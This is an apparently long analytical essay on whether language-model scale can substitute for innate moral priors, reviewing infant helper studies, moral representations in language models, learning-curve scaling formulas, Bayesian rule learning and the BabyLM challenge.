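# Data-budget and corpus-ablation experiments on whether scale can replace built-in moral priors

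## The dispute over moral priors and why existing models cannot settle it

Moral psychologists have long disagreed about where the basic distinctions of human morality come from. Nativists hold that people are born with some of them, or with a faculty that produces them from very little experience. Empiricists hold that children work them out from what they see and hear, using the same abilities they use to learn the names of animals and the rules of games. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, offer a new kind of evidence. Nobody builds a moral faculty into them, yet they produce moral judgments that resemble people's. It is still an open question whether that resemblance shows that enough data can replace built-in moral structure.

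Suppose a child hears that it was wrong to push Anna, wrong to push Ben and wrong to trip Carl. These examples fit the rule "don't hurt people", but they fit "don't hurt people whose names come early in the alphabet" equally well. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalization when several fit the data. A moral prior is an inductive bias towards some moral rules or distinctions over others, which the learner has before it sees the relevant data. Both sides accept that every learner that generalizes has some inductive bias. They disagree about whether any of the bias a mind starts with is about morality.

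Moral generalization means correctly judging new cases that differ from the training cases in wording, setting or structure. A child who has learned that pushing is wrong should also see that locking a classmate out in the cold is wrong and that pushing a swing is fine. This generalization is human-like when the verdicts on new cases match those most people give, including when people judge two similar-looking cases differently.

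A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining. A network that starts with random settings predicts each next word in an enormous collection of text, and training adjusts those settings to reduce its errors. The result is a base model, which developers turn into an assistant through post-training, a shorter stage that uses sample answers and ratings. Scale refers to both the amount of training text and the size of the network, but the amount of text matters more for a comparison with children.

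### The poverty of the moral stimulus

The nativist case is modeled on an argument from linguistics. Noam Chomsky and his followers argued that children arrive at rules of grammar that the sentences around them are too sparse to establish, and concluded that part of grammar is innate. John Mikhail's *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011) makes the parallel argument that people have a universal moral grammar, an innate faculty that lets a child acquire a system of moral rules from thin evidence.

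The main evidence is a pair of imaginary cases, which the philosopher Theresa Lopez describes in *Learning Moral Rules* (2018). In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the sidetrack case, a bystander can pull a switch to divert it to a track where it will kill one person, and most people find this permissible. In the footbridge case, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing someone off a bridge into its path, and most people find this impermissible, though the numbers are the same. These judgments fit the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm as a means to a good end is worse than equal harm as a side effect. The person on the bridge is used as the means of saving the five, while the person on the sidetrack dies as a side effect of saving them.

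Mikhail argues that judging this way requires keeping track of ends, means, side effects and elementary wrongs such as battery. A child cannot directly observe these abstract properties in an event. Parents do not explain them either, and few adults could state the doctrine if asked. Instruction and ordinary learning therefore seem implausible sources, so Mikhail credits an innate faculty instead.

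The argument attributes to nature whatever people know about right and wrong that their experience could not have taught them. It therefore depends on how much moral evidence a childhood contains and how much a capable learner could get out of it. Mikhail's case requires both to be small.

According to May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, Nichols holds that children have plenty of data and use a general principle of statistical inference to learn the distinctions between doing and allowing and between intended and merely foreseen harm. Lopez gives the example that adults may scold a child more harshly for taking another child's cookie than for failing to share. A few such observations across different situations could be enough for a learner to infer that harmful acts count as worse than harmful omissions.

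May is sympathetic to this account but points to gaps in it. Many everyday wrongs, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays, are omissions or foreseeable side effects, and a learner who settled on narrow rules everywhere would miss them. Rules such as "don't lie" also have exceptions that parents rarely spell out, and May suspects that children learn these through trial and consequence as well as by being told.

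In *Moral Nativism*, Sterelny disagrees with Mikhail on different grounds. Sterelny accepts that moral cognition develops reliably and is probably an evolved adaptation, but argues that adults support its development by organising the environment in which the next generation learns. If so, counting the words a child hears understates the evidence, because parents have arranged those words, and the situations in which they are said, to teach. A million words heard in family life might then contain more usable moral instruction than a million words from the web.

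The nativist estimates that a general-purpose learner could not learn the doctrine of double effect from a childhood's worth of evidence, and the empiricist estimates that it could. Neither side has measured this, and until recently nobody had a general-purpose learner to test. May remarks parenthetically that if AI systems turn out not to learn moral rules under the conditions human children are in, this might count as evidence against Nichols. Those conditions are demanding, and no leading language model meets them.

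### What infants prefer

Psychologists have looked more directly for innate moral preferences by testing children who have had little chance to learn any. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) showed infants a climber that tried and failed to get up a hill. One character pushed the climber up and another pushed it down. When an experimenter presented both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Infants also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and a neutral character to the hinderer. Based on this and later work, *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers* (2014) proposed an innate moral core that stays essentially intact through life and constrains the effects of later experience.

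Scarf and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, objected that infants might simply like whichever puppet they associate with the climber's cheerful bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, compared the bouncing with a social cue, the climber's gaze, and reported that infants' preference depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal as if trying to reach it.

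Replication has been the harder problem. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) repeated a version in which a puppet struggles to open a box. In the original, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper. In the first replication attempt, 15 of 24 did, which is not distinguishable from chance. In the second, which followed detailed advice from Hamlin, 12 of 24 did.

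Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) repeated the hill experiment in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*. They used animations made by Hamlin's group, and began testing only after Hamlin had confirmed that the procedure was close enough. Sixteen of 32 infants reached for the helper, compared with 23 of 32 in Hamlin's laboratory with the same animations. The experiment differed from the 2007 study in ways that might matter: the infants were older, they watched a video rather than live puppets, and they always saw six events instead of watching until their attention had dropped by half.

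The sample of 32 infants is also small. If 60% of infants really preferred helpers, about one in six samples of that size would still show 16 or fewer choosing the helper. If the true figure were above 80%, as the early studies suggested, such a result would almost never occur. The result is therefore strong evidence against the original effect size, but much weaker evidence on whether a modest preference exists.

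In *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*, Lucca and colleagues (2025) used the larger sample. They tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories across five continents and analyzed data from 567, aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months. In the hill scene, 49.34% preferred the helper. In a control version, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85% preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance. They concluded that the preference for helpers is weaker than earlier estimates, develops later, or is absent.

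That has not settled the dispute. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) had 24 infants watch a different scene at home over a video call, in which a bear drops its ball and one rabbit gives it back while another runs off with it. When the infants then saw the two rabbits side by side, they looked at the helper for about 10.1 seconds on average and at the hinderer for 6.6, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helper. The evidence for a preference was weaker when one of two rabbits broke its own pattern once. When the inconsistent act came after four consistent ones, only 27 of 48 infants looked more at the more helpful rabbit, and only one of several analyses showed a preference. When the inconsistent act came first, Woo and colleagues found no sign of a preference.

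This study and the multi-laboratory one differ in scene, age and measure (looking rather than reaching), so they don't contradict each other. Infants probably prefer helpers under some conditions, but the preference is much less dependable than it seemed in 2007. Even a reliable preference would give Mikhail's view little support, because preferring a rabbit that returns a ball doesn't require distinguishing harm as a means from harm as a side effect, and an eleven-month-old could have learned the preference from being helped. The failed replications don't refute Mikhail either, since an innate faculty can mature late, just as puberty begins years after birth.

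### What large models contain

Researchers can inspect a language model, unlike an infant, before it has learned anything. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) followed a small open model, OLMo-2 1B, through 37 checkpoints of its early pretraining. At the start, moral categories could be read out of the network with an accuracy of 0.51, which is chance. The internal layout of the categories had largely settled by somewhere between steps 2,000 and 5,000, and accuracy kept rising after that.

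So an untrained network contains no moral distinctions that anyone can read out, but this is weaker evidence against a moral prior than it sounds. A prior is a tendency to learn some things more readily than others, and a network could have that tendency without containing anything readable. "Early" in training also still means after a lot of text by human standards. OLMo-2 1B processes about two million tokens (words or pieces of words) per step, so 2,000 steps is about four billion tokens, or roughly thirty times as many words as the 100 million or so that a child hears by early adolescence.

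Research on larger models has examined how they represent morality once trained. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven base models and their seven post-trained counterparts, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concern into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they collected about 200 short scenarios, averaged the model's internal activity over them, and subtracted the average for a contrasting set to get a direction in the model's internal space. They then ran Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation through the model and checked whether, for example, the loyalty direction distinguished loyalty posts from a baseline of social convention.

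The directions separated the posts in all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, though the threshold was low. Yu and colleagues report an AUC above 0.55 throughout, where AUC is the chance that a post of the right kind scores higher than one of the wrong kind, and 0.5 is chance level. They also used whichever layer of each model separated the posts best. Still, adding a direction to a model's activations shifted its answers on a moral questionnaire the expected way, nearly in proportion to the amount added, in 68 of 70 cases. The base models already had these distinctions, whatever they are, before post-training, which had no uniform effect on them. It sharpened the distinction for care in Llama-3.1-8B and blurred the distinctions for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B.

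They also support judgments, as *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) found with four base models. When asked directly, one of them (Llama-3.1-8B) did barely better than guessing on everyday moral questions. A second procedure starts from a few random answers and keeps revising them, favouring sets in which the model can predict each answer from the others and no answers contradict each other. It uses no human moral labels. With this procedure, all four models reached at least 81% agreement with people's verdicts on 2,024 items sampled from Norm Bank, a large collection of crowdsourced moral judgments.

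On ETHICS, a benchmark divided by moral framework, the procedure took Mistral-7B from 67% to 96% on commonsense cases but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian ones, where the task is to pick the more pleasant of two outcomes. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of weighing consequences. Another possible explanation is that the models were trained on far more text resembling the commonsense cases. The longer ones come from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and web crawls collect a lot of that kind of writing.

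### Scale and moral content grow together

The models started with no moral distinctions that anyone could find, and after training on text they made distinctions close to ours. How far this supports empiricism depends on which nativist claim is in dispute. Writing about grammar, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) separates two claims that people often conflate. The strong claim is that no statistical learner could acquire the rules without innate knowledge, whatever its data. The weaker, developmental claim is that a child could not do so from what a child actually hears. Large models are a counterexample to the strong claim. They don't settle the developmental claim, which is why projects such as BabyLM train small models on about as much language as a child hears.

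The same division applies to morality, and Mikhail's argument, which concerns the poverty of a particular stimulus, is of the developmental kind. A model trained on a trillion words has not had so poor a stimulus. Its training data contains vastly more language of every kind, from which it could learn about people, intentions and consequences, and vastly more explicit moral discussion, such as advice columns, sermons, court reports and philosophy lectures on trolley problems. If, for illustration, one word in a thousand on the web belonged to a moral discussion, a trillion words would contain a billion words of moral discussion, ten times everything a child hears on all subjects by early adolescence. Training on more of the same web text increases both general language and moral discussion in proportion, so existing models cannot show which of the two produced the moral judgments.

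Tracing a model's answers back to its training text does not solve this problem. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched the public training data of OLMo-2-32B for phrases that matched 26,382 of the model's English answers to moral questions. Of the matching documents, 96.4% came from pretraining and 2.8% from post-training, and more than 90% came from a general web crawl. Only about 3.1% of the words in the answers were in passages copied verbatim. Correct and incorrect answers overlapped with the training text almost equally, so copying does not explain the correct ones.

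The low overlap is evidence against the crudest explanation, that the model recites stored verdicts, but much weaker evidence against the idea that the model learned its verdicts from text that states them. A thousand forum posts condemning theft from a roommate, each in different words, would teach the verdict without leaving a long phrase to match. The 96.4% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because pretraining text makes up nearly all of the training data, so a search for arbitrary phrases would also find most of its matches there. Farid and colleagues caution that the matches do not establish that any document caused a judgment.

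Their results include something close to a natural experiment on the amount of data, but it has the same difficulty. They compared the answers of 13 models to moral dilemmas with the judgments of people who speak six languages, each judging in their own language. Agreement, on a score where 1 is perfect, was 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Most models train mainly on English, so the gap may reflect the amount of training text in each language. It may also reflect the amount of moral discussion, since a model with less Hindi text also has less moral discussion in Hindi. Models can also apply what they learned in English to Hindi, and the dilemmas and the people who judged them differ between languages.

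### Pulling the causes apart

Changing how a model is trained would separate the causes. The simplest change is to train a network on only about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by early adolescence, and test it on moral cases unlike any in the text. This would be a roughly fair test of the developmental claim. A failure would be ambiguous, however, because a network trained on so little text could lack the moral evidence or fail to understand the sentences.

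To find out what the moral talk contributes, researchers can remove it from the training text, keep the total number of words fixed, and train a new network from scratch. They need a new network because there is no reliable way to remove what an existing model has already learned from moral text. If the new network still distinguishes means from side effects, it must have got the distinction from other text, such as ordinary stories involving plans, accidents and blame, or from its own inductive bias.

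The remaining intervention is to add the structure that nativists say children have. Two networks train on the same small amount of text, but one starts with a bias towards particular moral distinctions. If Mikhail is right about how little children learn about morality from experience, the network with the bias should generalize better to new cases, and the other should need much more text to catch up.

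## What it means for scale to substitute for a prior

A network without a moral prior may still match one with such a prior by training on more text. How much more text it needs depends on its learning curve, a plot of its error against the amount of training data. Error here means the share of new moral cases on which the network's verdict differs from the one most people give.

A simple formula describes the learning curves of many neural networks:

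E(D) = c + a·D^(−b)

D is the amount of training data and E(D) is the error after that much data. The floor, c, is the error that would remain however large D became. The starting handicap, a, sets how much error training has to remove, and the rate, b, sets how quickly it does so.

Suppose two learners have the same floor and the same rate, and the prior only lowers the handicap, from a₀ to a₁. They reach the same error when

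a₀·D₀^(−b) = a₁·D₁^(−b)

where D₀ is the data that the learner without the prior needs and D₁ is the data that the learner with it needs. Rearranging gives

D₀ / D₁ = (a₀ / a₁)^(1/b)

This ratio is the data-equivalence factor, which is how many times as much data a learner without the prior needs to match a learner with it. A prior that halves a has the same effect as 2^(1/0.5) = 4 times the data if b is 0.5, and 2^(1/0.1) = 1,024 times if b is 0.1.

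Measured rates vary widely. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) examined learning curves in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Its rates ran from 0.07 to 0.35 and depended mostly on the domain, according to the review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021). The review also cites a study that estimated a floor along with the rate and found rates of 0.3 and 0.7. Leaving out the floor makes a curve that is levelling off look like one that is falling slowly, so an error in the floor, c, also distorts the rate, b.

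The table below shows how many words a learner without the prior would need to do as well as a learner who has a prior that halves *a*, and who has heard 100 million words, roughly a childhood's worth.

| Rate b | Data-equivalence factor | Words needed without the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | about 20,000 | 2 trillion |
| 0.1 | 1,024 | 100 billion |
| 0.35 | 7.2 | 720 million |
| 0.5 | 4 | 400 million |
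| 0.7 | 2.7 | 270 million |

At a rate b of 0.1, a hundred billion words would replace the prior. No child could hear that many, but they are a tenth of a trillion-word training set. Data might therefore be able to replace the prior for a large language model but not for a child. The factor is also very sensitive to b when b is small. If b were actually 0.12 instead of 0.10, the factor would drop from 1,024 to about 320.

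### When no amount of data is enough

However, more data can't fully substitute for a prior that lowers c. If one learner's error levels off at 20% and another's at 5%, the first will never get down to 10%, however much data it gets, so the data-equivalence factor at 10% error is infinite.

Some of the floor may come from noise in the human verdicts, which affects every learner. The rest comes from what the data leave out. If everyone harmed in the training examples has a name from early in the alphabet, like Anna, Ben and Carl, a million more such examples won't distinguish "don't hurt people" from "don't hurt people whose names come early in the alphabet". A learner that prefers the second rule will keep misjudging cases about Zoe, while a learner biased towards rules based on harm alone will get them right.

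But a single story about Zoe could fix this. So the floor depends on the data source and the test cases as well as the learner. More text of the same kind may not lower the floor, but more varied text may, and a larger web crawl usually adds both kinds. A wrong prior can also raise the floor. For example, a learner certain that omissions are never wrong may do well at first but never learn that neglect can be wrong.

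### Whether a prior changes the rate

The formula for the factor assumes that both learners improve at the same rate. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* provides decent evidence for this in ordinary machine learning. It found that better network designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper.

A counterexample comes from physics, where rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces on its atoms with it. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network to predict these energies and forces. One kind had to learn the effect of rotation from examples, and the others had it built in to varying degrees. Error fell faster with data when more symmetry was built in. The scaling exponent was 0.31 without built-in symmetry, and 0.39, 0.50 and 0.75 with progressively richer forms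 of it.

When the rates differ that much, there is no single data-equivalence factor. Each time the most structured network gets ten times more data, the unstructured one needs about 260 times more to match its error, because 10^(0.75/0.31) is about 260. More data would still get the unstructured network to any given level of error, since Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found floors close to zero, but the lower the target error, the larger the multiple of the structured network's data it would need.

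*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) reports a more mixed result on a different task, predicting how solid objects move and collide. It compares a transformer, the standard design for language models, with a version that has the symmetries of space built in. The structured network had a steeper rate (0.73 against 0.38) but also a far larger fitted a (469 against 0.2). It had about half the error at every computing budget tested, although comparing a alone would have suggested that the symmetry was a severe handicap. Values of a are therefore comparable only between learners with the same rate.

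With small datasets the structured network was well ahead, but the standard one caught up after thousands of passes over the same examples, with random changes such as rotations on each pass. I would be wary of calling this a case of data replacing a prior, because Brehmer and colleagues knew which changes leave the physics intact and built that knowledge into the examples. In moral training, the equivalent would be to copy each story with different names and places but the same verdict. That teaches a network that names and places don't matter, so an experimenter who did it to the network "without a prior" would be supplying one through the training data.

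It is unclear which of these patterns a moral prior would follow. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) reports that the rate stayed the same when researchers merged the categories a network had to learn into broader ones, which suggests that the rate depends mainly on the inputs rather than on their labels. If that holds for moral cases, a bias about which acts are wrong would mostly lower a. A bias that changed how a network represents intentions and consequences might also raise b. This is speculative. Small amounts of data add a complication, because networks do little better than guessing before their error starts to follow the formula, and a network trained on only as much text as a child encounters might still be at that stage on moral questions. It is safer to get the factor by measuring both curves and comparing how much data each learner needed to reach the same error.

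*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) allows a rough comparison of this kind for social norms. Its artificial agent inferred which norms experienced agents were following by weighing candidate rules against their behaviour. It learned most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier learners without such structure needed millions, which would make the factor at least several thousand. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because the figure of millions comes from other work. The structured agent also tended to "over-learn", crediting the others with norms they weren't following, so the two kinds of learner may not have reached the same error.

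### How a general learner can acquire a bias

A learner can start with a prior, but it can also acquire a bias from some of its data and apply it to the rest. Nichols uses this idea in *Rational rules* to explain how children come to distinguish doing from allowing.

Part of the explanation is the size principle, which favours the narrowest hypothesis that fits the examples. May illustrates it with a friend who secretly picks a die with six to ten sides and rolls it twelve times, getting a number below six every time. A ten-sided die could have produced those rolls, but they are about 460 times more likely with a six-sided die, since (10/6)^12 ≈ 460.

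The same reasoning applies to rules. Suppose a child learns of three violations of a new rule: Tom spilled the paint, Mia spilled the glue and Sam spilled the juice. The rule might be "don't spill things", or it might be "don't spill things or let them spill". Assume the second rule can be broken in one way by omission for every way it can be broken by an act, so it is twice as broad. If the examples are a random sample of violations, each one is twice as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one. Three examples therefore favour the narrow rule by 2^3 = 8 to 1. A child who initially considered the two rules equally likely should now be about 89% confident that the rule covers only acts.

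Random sampling is a big assumption. If adults comment on spills they see someone cause but overlook those someone failed to prevent, the child would hear the same three examples under either rule, so the examples would favour neither rule.

This calculation also converts an innate bias into a number of examples. A child born with 8-to-1 odds in favour of act-based rules starts where an undecided child would be after three examples. After both have heard a hundred examples, the first child is still three ahead, so the data-equivalence factor has shrunk to 103/100. A learner choosing between two ready-made hypotheses therefore makes up for a missing prior quickly, but a learner whose error follows the formula above stays behind by a constant multiple. Much of the dispute over moral learning is about which of these learners a child resembles.

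Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, proposed the size principle as an alternative to both emotional reactions and an innate moral grammar. In their experiments, described in the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants saw examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and then judged other cases. If every example showed someone doing something that caused a particular outcome, participants extended the rule to other such acts, but not to cases where someone failed to prevent the outcome. They applied it to omissions only if the examples had included some.

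According to the post, this is sensible for arbitrary rules but doubtful as a way to treat moral ones. Someone who asks what a rule is for may see, without an example, that it should also cover omissions. This criticizes the rule-learner's morals more than the psychology, but it also identifies a way of generalizing that the size principle leaves out.

Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, point out that participants in the 2016 experiments needed only a single case of someone intentionally causing the outcome to infer that the rule was act-based. This is weak evidence, because one example favours the narrower, act-based rule by only 2 to 1 if the alternative is twice as broad. Participants therefore probably expected rules to be act-based before the experiment, and a nativist would say they were born with that expectation.

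Ayars and Nichols think people may have learned to expect rules about acts by forming an overhypothesis, which is a belief about what a whole class of hypotheses tends to be like. The philosopher Nelson Goodman, who introduced the term, gave the example of someone who draws marbles from several bags and finds that each bag contains only one colour. A single blue marble from a new bag is then good evidence that the rest of that bag is blue. Likewise, someone who has learned many rules, most of them about acts, has reason to expect the next rule to be about acts.

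Ayars and Nichols ran three studies to see whether people form overhypotheses about rules:

- In one, participants learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based rules, which also forbid allowing an outcome. Those who had learned the consequence-based rules were more likely to think that a new rule forbade allowing its outcome.
- In another, participants learned either one consequence-based rule or three. Three made them more likely to expect a new rule to be consequence-based.
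- In the last, participants saw examples of laws that punish only deliberate acts or of strict-liability laws, which punish accidents too. Those who saw the strict-liability laws were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

These results show that a few rules are enough to shift the expectation. They don't show where the expectation came from, since an innate default could shift just as easily, and the participants had been learning rules for years before the experiment. The explanation also holds only if most of the rules children meet are act-based, which is plausible and could in principle be checked by counting those rules.

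If Ayars and Nichols are right, a person can have a moral prior about the next rule without being born with it. In the learning curve, data about old rules has lowered the value of *a* for new ones. Inductive bias distillation uses the same idea, with researchers giving a network a bias by first training it on many related tasks.

### Evidence from children

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether children use the size principle to work out which people a rule applies to. They told 120 children aged five to eight about an island inhabited by two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks. The children saw four members of one group break a rule, for example by wearing a ribbon, and then judged whether others wearing ribbons were breaking it too. Some children were told that this group made up 20% of the island, and others that it made up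 80%. If the rule applied to everyone, four violations in a row from a small minority would be a suspicious coincidence, so the size principle predicts that children in the 20% condition will be more likely to think the rule applies only to that group.

Seven- and eight-year-olds behaved roughly as predicted. They restricted the rule to the observed group in 33% of usable trials when that group was a minority and in 18% when it was a majority. Five- and six-year-olds usually applied the rule to everyone, whatever the group's size, though they showed some signs of sensitivity to size when they put the rule into their own words.

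Both the children and a separate sample of 480 adults read the rules more broadly than the size principle alone predicts. In the minority condition, an unbiased Bayesian learner would almost never extend the rule to the other group, but adults did so 28% of the time and children 52%. Some such bias is unavoidable, because a learner that follows the size principle with no prior preference among all logically possible rules would settle on one covering exactly the cases it has seen, and would never generalize. Partington and colleagues suggest that the bias towards broad rules may be another overhypothesis, and they leave its origin open.

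The ages are also a problem for the empiricist. Partington and colleagues cite evidence that children as young as three have a subtle understanding of rules. If children don't reliably use the statistics of violations until about seven, those statistics can't easily explain what they knew at three. But this study was about who a rule covers, and children may learn about acts and omissions earlier.

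### Mikhail's objection

Mikhail considers Nichols's theory the most interesting reply to nativism so far, but rejects it. One of his objections is that Nichols presupposes too much, including the list of hypotheses, the statistical methods for choosing between them, and the concepts of agent, intention, cause and wrong, which a learner needs to even consider the hypothesis "don't intentionally cause this". Mikhail also argues that showing how children might learn a rule is not enough, because nativists claim that such learning is improbable, not impossible.

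The most serious objection is that children end up knowing more than the simple prohibitions tested in the experiments. Ordinary morality also includes self-defence, duress, provocation, honest mistakes, a duty to rescue, negligence and the doctrine of double effect. Many of these require comparing what someone did with the alternatives. Negligence, for instance, depends on whether a precaution was available and whether the risk was reasonable without it. According to Mikhail, nothing in the experiments shows that anyone could learn such rules from examples.

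Nichols offers an explanation for part of double effect. As May explains it, the harms people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee. Someone who makes a classmate cry to create a diversion intends the crying, while someone who sets off the fire alarm may only foresee that a classmate will cry. If all the violations a child hears about are intentional, the size principle favours the narrower rule against intended harm. Once the child hears adults condemn negligent accidents too, that rule no longer fits and the child infers a broader one.

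An empiricist can also concede most of the point about concepts. A child needs the concepts of agent, intention and cause to predict what people will do, so having them, even innately, is not a moral prior. Even a complex rule can be learned from few examples if they are well chosen. If a rule could include or leave out any of 20 conditions, there would be about a million possible rules, but 20 examples that each eliminated half of the remaining rules would be enough to find the right one.

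I think this is the empiricist's best reply, but it depends on "well-chosen" examples, and a child doesn't choose the examples. To distinguish a rule about means from a rule about intended harm in general, a child needs cases where the two rules lead to different judgments, and those may be rare in a family home. The size principle also doesn't yet account for the rest of double effect, which permits a harmful side effect only if the good outweighs it. Mikhail is right that nobody has demonstrated this kind of learning in people. Researchers can test whether ordinary language contains enough of the right examples by training a network on text they control.

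### A scaling law for moral judgment

A published curve already relates scale to human-like moral judgment. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations with 270 million to 1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. It used scenarios from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The scenarios vary nine factors, such as the number of people, their ages and whether they are crossing legally. Takemoto estimated how strongly each factor influenced a model's choices, then measured the distance between the model's nine estimates and the corresponding nine for people.

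The distance between models and people fell in proportion to size^(−0.10). A model ten times larger was about 21% closer to people on average, and halving the distance would take about 1,024 times as many parameters. Size explained half of the variation in distance between models (R² = 0.50). Even after allowing for differences between model families, a typical model's distance differed from the fitted line by about as much as a tenfold increase in size would reduce it.

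Takemoto's exponent of 0.10 describes how the distance shrinks as the number of parameters grows. The study did not vary or record the amount of training text, so the exponent can't be used as b to conclude that a prior that halves a is worth a thousand times the data. The fitted curve also has no floor, so it can't show whether the distance would keep shrinking or level off, which is what someone asking whether scale can replace a prior most needs to know.

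The models differ in many ways besides size. Most had been through post-training, in which developers may shape moral answers directly. The sizes of the proprietary models are estimates, and most developers don't disclose their training data. Takemoto checked whether newer models did better at a given size and found no such trend, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so there was little variation in age to test. Models that reason at length before answering gave answers closer to people's, especially among the smaller models, so some of the improvement doesn't depend on size.

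The test is also narrow. Only one of the nine factors, whether the car swerves or stays on course, resembles the distinction between acts and omissions, and none separates harm as a means from harm as a side effect. The human answers came mostly from Western countries. A model could also score well without having memorized the scenarios, which Takemoto argues is impossible because there are far too many combinations. The Moral Machine's main findings are public, so a model could have read that people prefer to save the young over the old, more people over fewer, and humans over pets, and applied those preferences.

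To measure b for moral generalization, researchers would have to train one network design from scratch on several known amounts of text and test it on cases that the text doesn't contain.

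## Training on the amount of language a child hears

Since 2023, researchers have competed each year in BabyLM to train the best language model on no more text than a child might hear. The competition shows how much a network can learn about language in general from that amount of text. Although it wasn't designed to test theories of morality, a few researchers have used its models or source texts to study moral judgment.

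### The rules of BabyLM

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) starts from an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12, which the organizers rounded up to 100 million. The challenge's main track, Strict, allows 100 million words of training data. Strict-Small allows 10 million, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years. By comparison, Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026).

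The estimate covers everything said within the child's hearing. Only part of that is addressed to the child, and the amount varies by a factor of ten or more across cultures and social groups. Children who are rarely spoken to presumably still learn right from wrong, so 100 million words is a generous budget for a model of moral learning.

Entrants may choose their own text, but the organizers also supply a corpus. In 2023, film subtitles made up 31% of it, Wikipedia 25% and speech to children only 5%. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 corpus, which is closer to what a child hears. It has 28.4 million words from CHILDES, a public archive of transcribed conversations between children and their caretakers, and 25.5 million from children's stories. Film subtitles supply 21.8 million, Wikipedia in simple English 15.3 million, and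 conversations between adults about 8 million.

At first, entrants could train on the same text as many times as they liked. In 2024, models that repeated it more scored better, which favoured teams with more computers and was unlike how children learn language. Since 2025, the rules have capped the total number of words a model reads, counting repeats, at 1 billion in Strict and 100 million in Strict-Small. This usually allows ten passes over the corpus, which is still more repetition than a child gets, although the organizers point out that children may replay some of what they hear in memory.

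*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the nine measures for 2026, none of which is about morality. The best known, BLiMP, uses minimal pairs, sentences that differ in one respect. A model passes an item if it gives "the keys are on the table" a higher probability than "the keys is on the table". EWoK tests elementary knowledge of the world, and Entity Tracking tests whether a model can tell what is in a box after someone has moved things. Others cover further points of grammar, everyday physical actions, inferences about whether a new kind of animal has the properties of its category, and reading comprehension after extra training. Two compare the model with people by testing whether it assigns low probability to the words that people read slowly and whether it learns words in the order children do.

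The 2026 edition of BabyLM added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together, and merged two little-used tracks, one for training with images and one for training with a teacher model, into the main ones. The organizers also cleaned the corpus, because a study had found more hateful text in it than in the training data of some larger models. Insults and abuse are evidence about how people treat each other, so a difference in moral judgment between a 2025 model and a 2026 model might come from the cleaning.

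### Grammar comes before knowledge of the world

Winning entries have mostly changed the network or its training task rather than the text. The 2023 winners used LTG-BERT, a transformer with several recent refinements that is trained to fill in blanked-out words. Their models outscored Llama 2, which was trained on trillions of words. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, is trained both to fill in blanks and to predict the next word. Many entrants have trained models on easy text before harder text, but Warstadt and colleagues found that this mostly didn't help.

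In 2025 the organizers used GPT-BERT as a baseline, and none of that year's Strict entries beat it. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-BERT's best version averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, while the winning entry, which uses a diffusion method, averaged 58.4. On BLiMP, some models came close to a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. On EWoK, most scores were between about 50% and 54%, and guessing would score 50%.

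The same gap appeared before the 2026 workshop, on the Strict-Small leaderboard that Yang and colleagues recorded on 8 September. The top model averaged 42.25 across the nine measures and was developed by their AI system, which had run the research programme itself. Among the ten leading models they list, BLiMP scores ranged from 67% to 73%. Scores for everyday physical knowledge ranged from 36% to 41%, where guessing gives 37.5%. Entity Tracking scores ranged from 17% to 29%, where guessing would give about 20%, based on the five answer options in the 2025 version of the test.

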